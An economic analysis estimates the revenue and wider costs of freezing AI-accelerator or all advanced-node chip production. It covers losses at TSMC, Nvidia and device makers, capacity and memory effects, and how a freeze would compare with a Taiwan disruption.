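Freezing AI accelerators alone would cost TSMC about a third of its revenue. Freezing every chip made at 7 nanometres and below would cost it between two-thirds and four-fifths, and moving the limit to 16 nanometres would add only a little more. But foundry revenue is a poor guide to the wider harm, because most of the losses from a selective freeze would fall on a few very profitable companies, while a wholesale freeze would also take new phones, laptops and servers off the market.

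### TSMC's losses under three freezes

TSMC earned $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Market Business News reported, which is about $187 billion a year. Revenue for 2026 itself will probably be nearer $176 billion, because sales rose in every quarter. The calculation for a freeze at 7 nanometres goes as follows:

1. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue.
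2. Wafers account for about 85 per cent of all its revenue, by heise's estimate. The lost wafer revenue is therefore 0.79 × 0.85 × $187 billion, or about $126 billion a year.
3. The remaining 15 per cent comes from packaging, testing, masks and other work. If that shrank in the same proportion, the total loss would be 0.79 × $187 billion, or about $148 billion.

For the 16-nanometre limit, TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts the 16- and 20-nanometre nodes together at 6 per cent of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Their share has probably fallen since then as the newest nodes have grown, so the table uses an estimate of 5.5 per cent.

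| Freeze | TSMC revenue lost per year | Share of total | Main products that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators only | $35–77 billion | 19–41% | Data-centre AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |
| Everything at 7 nm and below | $126–148 billion | 67–79% | AI accelerators, current phone and laptop processors, most new server processors, recent gaming cards and consoles |
| Everything at 16 nm and below | $134–158 billion | 72–85% | All of the above, cheaper phone chips, older gaming cards, many network and car-computer chips |

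Other manufacturers would lose money too. Samsung and SMIC together earn about $25 billion a year from foundry work, but only part of it comes from these nodes. Intel would lose much more, because a wholesale freeze would stop most of its current products. It makes many of its own processors, so they don't appear in foundry revenue, but its total revenue was about $53 billion in 2024.

### How much of TSMC's computing revenue comes from accelerators

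The range for the selective freeze is wide because TSMC's accounts don't separate accelerators from other processors. High-performance computing, the category that includes both, brings in about $127 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. That is the upper limit for accelerators, but their actual revenue is much lower because the category also covers chips for cheap PCs and games consoles, as Tom's Hardware explains.

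The low figure in the table comes from TSMC. In January 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that AI accelerators had made up nearly 19 per cent of revenue in 2025, as 洪 reported in *台積電法說》魏哲家：AI需求是真的 今年美元營收年增30％* (2026). At today's pace, 19 per cent of revenue is about $35 billion. The real figure should be higher, because accelerator sales have probably grown faster than the rest of the business since 2025.

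The high figure assumes that accelerators explain all the recent growth in computing:

1. In the third quarter of 2025, high-performance computing brought in 57 per cent of $33.1 billion, or $18.9 billion.
2. A year later it brought in 68 per cent of $46.7 billion, or $31.8 billion. The increase is $12.9 billion.
3. If accelerators were already 19 per cent of revenue in the earlier quarter, they brought in $6.3 billion then.
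4. Adding the whole increase gives $19.2 billion a quarter, or about $77 billion a year.

This is probably an overestimate, because other computing chips also grew. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents were reviving demand for ordinary processors in data centres. In October he said networking chips were growing too, according to UDN's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026).

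A calculation by node gives a figure between the two. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). The 3-nanometre node brings in 33 per cent of wafer revenue, so AI's share of that node is about 20 per cent of wafer revenue. If accelerators also bring in half of the 5-nanometre revenue, which is a guess, the total is 34 per cent, or $54 billion a year. Packaging might raise it to $65 billion. The SemiAnalysis figure covers "AI-related" wafers and may include some chips that a selective freeze would permit, but $65 billion seems a reasonable working figure.

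Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 per cent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. This is much lower than SemiAnalysis's estimate, but they could both be right, because SemiAnalysis describes a later year and only the 3-nanometre node, to which all four companies are moving their accelerators at the same time.

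It's harder to reconcile Epoch AI's estimate with TSMC's. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists about $64 billion of 3- and 5-nanometre wafer revenue at TSMC in 2025, and 12 per cent of that is less than $8 billion. TSMC's figure, 19 per cent of its total revenue, comes to about $23 billion. Packaging explains part of the gap. For it to explain all of the gap, TSMC would have had to earn about $25,000 on each of the roughly 600,000 wafers that went through its CoWoS lines, which is more than Epoch AI thinks it charges for a finished 3-nanometre wafer. Either TSMC defines accelerators more broadly, or Epoch AI undercounts them. TSMC's figure is the safer starting point for estimating the cost of a freeze, because the company knows its own revenue.

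### What the finished chips sell for

A foundry receives only a small part of an accelerator's price. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 93 per cent of the company's revenue, and at that rate it comes to about $430 billion a year. The figure includes processors and networking equipment that a selective freeze wouldn't ban, but customers buy most of these to use with accelerators.

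AMD would lose sales too, and Google and Amazon would lose the accelerators they design for their own data centres. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use up to 77 per cent of the wafers for AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. The other designers therefore account for a substantial minority of those wafers, but one can't scale up Nvidia's revenue to include them, because Google and Amazon keep most of their accelerators for themselves.

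The $430 billion already includes what Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers, so adding their losses would count that money twice.

Measured in the same way, a wholesale freeze at 7 nanometres and below would cost about $200 billion a year more than a selective one. TSMC earns very roughly $70 billion a year from chips in this range other than accelerators. If designers sell these for about twice what they pay the foundry, which is typical for companies such as AMD and Qualcomm, the chips are worth around $140 billion. Intel's processors make up the rest. On this crude estimate, the selective freeze would already account for about two-thirds of the chip sales lost under the wholesale freeze.

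The comparison would look very different if it used the value of finished products. People buy about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, worth nearly $500 billion at $400 each, and nobody can sell one without a processor. Laptops, servers and consoles would add to that total.

### What people could still buy

Under a selective freeze, people could buy the same phones and laptops as before, with any exceptions depending on the cut-off. If the freeze also covered Nvidia's larger gaming cards or its car computers, it would affect part of the business that Nvidia calls edge computing, which earned $8.2 billion in the same quarter, or about $33 billion a year.

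A 7-nanometre freeze would set phones back almost a decade. Apple last launched a flagship phone with a processor made on a node larger than 7 nanometres in 2017, when it used a 10-nanometre node. Cheap phones would be affected less at first, because some still use processors from the 16-nanometre family. Samsung could keep making its 8-nanometre chips, including those in Nvidia's gaming cards from 2020. Those cards have a TPP of up to about 2,300, so this freeze wouldn't stop AI computing from growing either, but would make it far more expensive.

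Moving the wholesale freeze's limit to 16 nanometres would cost TSMC only another $8–10 billion a year, but it would greatly reduce what people could still buy, because phone and car companies would lose the node they would otherwise fall back on. The best remaining node would be the one Apple used for a phone it launched in 2014. Production of Tesla's 2019 car computer, which is made at 14 nanometres, would also stop.

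Neither freeze would affect devices already in use. People would keep their phones longer and repair them more often, and companies would do the same with servers. In the first year, this might feel like a bad shortage of new models. After five or ten years, ordinary devices would wear out, and only inferior ones would be available to replace them.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

A shortage of cheap chips severely disrupted car production in 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed early in the pandemic, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait for chips. In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cause the industry to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue.

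Most of the missing chips were simple controllers made on old nodes, which none of the three freezes would stop. But the shortage still shows that the harm from losing a chip can exceed its price. Car chips bring TSMC only 4 per cent of its revenue, or about $7.5 billion a year. A carmaker that had designed a model around a forbidden computer couldn't sell that model, however little the computer cost. The shipment holds reported at TSMC in November 2026 suggest that ordinary chips could be held up even under a rule that permits them.

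Governments can announce a planned freeze in advance, which is a big advantage over the events of 2021. With two years' notice, a carmaker could redesign its electronics for a permitted chip or buy enough of the old one to last through the model's life. But AI companies would use the same notice to order as many accelerators as they could. At Nvidia's present rate, two years of sales to data centres would be $860 billion. A wholesale freeze would give everyone the same deadline, while rules that distinguished accelerators from ordinary chips would let governments give long notice for ordinary chips and almost none for accelerators.

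### Studies of a Taiwan disruption

No study seems to have modelled a planned halt to advanced chipmaking. The closest studies model the loss of Taiwan's factories.

In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a complete one-year stop at Taiwan's foundries would cost makers of electronic devices $490 billion in revenue. If the factories never reopened, replacing their capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

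In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group modelled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It estimated that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips might lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. Including other disruptions to trade and finance, it put the economic activity at risk at more than $2 trillion, not counting the effects of any sanctions or military response.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10 per cent of the world's output, and that a blockade would cost about 5 per cent. Those totals include the effects of disrupted shipping and financial market shocks as well as missing chips.

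The $490 billion figure is the most useful for judging a wholesale freeze because it isolates the loss of chips. It overstates the cost in one way, by including the old nodes that make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). At the wafer prices Epoch AI assumes, only about 1.3 million of these were on the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes. TSMC would still ship most of its wafers under any of the three freezes.

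But the figure also understates the cost, because it is old and covers only Taiwan. TSMC's revenue has more than tripled since 2021. After a war or an earthquake, other countries could build replacement factories, which a wholesale freeze would forbid. Companies that can survive one bad year by running down their stocks also couldn't do so for twenty years.

A wholesale freeze would probably cost less in its first year than a war over Taiwan would, because shipping and bank lending would continue. Over a decade or more, the missing chips might cost several trillion dollars. Nobody appears to have calculated this figure properly, and anyone proposing such a freeze should calculate it.

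### Capacity and memory for other products

A selective freeze would have some benefits for people who buy phones and computers. AI companies have been outbidding everyone else for factory capacity. In November 2025 Wei said that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, 2025). A selective freeze would end that shortage almost immediately.

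Phone and computer makers couldn't use all the capacity a freeze would release, though. Judging by TSMC's revenue and Epoch AI's prices, the company produces perhaps 650,000 3-nanometre wafers a quarter. If AI takes just under 60 per cent of them, a freeze would release up to 390,000 a quarter. Each wafer could hold about 600 phone processors the size of Apple's A17. Allowing for faulty processors, that is enough for nearly 800 million extra phones a year. People buy 1.2 billion phones a year, and only the expensive ones have 3-nanometre processors.

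Phone demand is also weak now, and SemiAnalysis says the wafers phone makers give up go straight to AI chips. After a selective freeze, TSMC would therefore have idle lines and probably cut prices. It could move some work between nodes, since it already shares capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. But it would have very little use for most of its CoWoS capacity, since the four big accelerator designers took more than 90 per cent of that capacity in 2025.

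Switching memory production from HBM to ordinary DRAM would bring a bigger benefit. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to The Decoder, so a memory maker that switched a production line could get roughly three times as many bits from the same wafers. The four big accelerator designers bought over 90 per cent of HBM by value in 2025, in a market that the memory maker Micron put at $35 billion, so nearly all HBM capacity would become available.

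TSMC has said that rising component prices are hurting consumer products, and memory is presumably one of the main causes. Cheaper memory would help nearly all makers of phones, laptops and cars. The memory makers would lose their most profitable product but could still sell the output of most of their lines, while TSMC could not sell most of its CoWoS output.

They also hold contracts that a freeze would put in doubt. By late October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of new multi-year memory agreements. It expects $203 billion of that to fall due in its next financial year. If a treaty banned accelerators, courts or governments would have to decide who bears the losses on these contracts.

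A wholesale freeze would also free up memory, but there would be far fewer new phones and computers to put it in. The logic factories would sit idle until governments lifted the freeze or the owners converted them to older nodes. According to TSMC, demand for older chips is not that strong outside a few areas such as power management and camera sensors. But it would rise quickly if designers couldn't get newer chips.

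### Who would pay for the next node?

TSMC takes about five to seven years to bring a new node from the start of development to volume production. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on new plants and equipment in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent of that, or $42–51 billion, going to advanced nodes. Its phone business brings in only about $39 billion a year, so TSMC could hardly keep expanding at that rate if AI companies stopped ordering.

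TSMC could probably still develop new nodes, but more slowly. For years Apple was the only customer able to fund new capacity. It no longer is, although SemiAnalysis still considered it TSMC's largest customer in January 2026, according to MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected Apple's share of early production to shrink at the 2-nanometre node and grow again at A14, which suits phones as well as data centres. Without accelerators, Apple and the makers of server processors would have to pay for A14 between them, and they might prefer to wait.

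A selective freeze wouldn't ruin TSMC, because it would cut sales by $65 billion, from the present $187 billion to $122 billion, which is about their 2025 level. The 2025 figure follows from TSMC's expected growth of 44 per cent this year, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC made a net profit of about $55 billion in 2025. Its profit after a freeze would be lower, because it would have to charge less for its wafers and has since paid for a lot of equipment that would stand idle.

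A freeze at 7 nanometres would leave TSMC with only $39–61 billion a year. Its $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026 was enough to survive for some time if it stopped building. But it would have to lay off much of its workforce or ask governments to pay for idle plants. It would also have to abandon most of its expansion, which includes 20 plants under construction, 13 in Taiwan, and a promised $265 billion investment in Arizona. The engineers needed for a restart might leave before it happened.

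People who want to slow AI may welcome the delay to new nodes. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into faster AI chips anyway, and a poorer TSMC would do less of it even if inspectors forbade nothing. But phones and ordinary servers would also improve more slowly, even under a freeze that permitted them all. Counting only the chips that a foundry refuses would miss this harm to other products.

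### Is a selective freeze cheap?

A selective freeze would affect only a tiny share of chips. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, built up over several years, equal fewer than one in 50,000 of the semiconductors sold in a single year. Epoch AI's figure of 12 per cent of advanced wafers means accelerators used about 400,000 wafers, less than 3 per cent of the 15 million wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in 2025. This supports Scher and colleagues' expectation of small spillovers, at least for the supply of other products.

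A selective freeze would deprive Nvidia of nearly all its revenue and TSMC of its main source of growth, and data-centre construction would suffer too. By the figures given earlier, a large data centre costs about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing, against $30,000 for the chip itself. If that ratio held for everything Nvidia sells to data centres, the freeze would put about $700 billion of spending a year in doubt. Much of the investment in power supply, cooling and buildings has no other obvious use on that scale. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warned that chipmakers would quickly feel even a slower pace of AI spending.

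However, the lost revenue overstates the lost wealth. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after paying for production. A cloud company that doesn't buy a $30,000 accelerator can spend the money on something else. The engineers, electricity and building materials also become available for other projects, though not immediately. Shareholders, including pension funds, would lose a great deal, but a large part of the $430 billion is a payment from one company to another rather than the cost of making anything.

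The larger economic loss is the AI that people would otherwise have used. Existing accelerators would keep running, so nobody would lose today's chatbots, but companies could serve many more customers only with better software or less suitable chips. How much that matters depends on what more AI computing would have achieved and how dangerous it would have been, which can't be determined from chip-industry accounts. People who expect it to cure diseases safely will consider the loss very large, while those who expect it to produce an uncontrollable superintelligence will regard the lost computing as the whole benefit of the freeze.

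A wholesale freeze would impose the same losses on AI as a selective one, and would also stop new phones, computers and servers. This would reduce chip sales by perhaps another $200 billion a year, and the products that depend on those chips are worth several times that. In return, governments would not have to distinguish accelerators from other chips. A reliable way of reviewing chip designs could therefore cost billions of dollars a year and still be much cheaper than a wholesale freeze.

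The cost of a selective freeze is also rising quickly. It would have cost TSMC about $23 billion a year in 2025, and the working figure is now $65 billion, nearly three times as much. SemiAnalysis projects that AI will take 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow by at least 50 per cent a year between 2024 and 2029, against nearly 25 per cent for the whole company. At those rates, accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue would rise from 19 per cent in 2025 to about 40 per cent in 2029, and it may get there sooner given the growth in the company's computing business.
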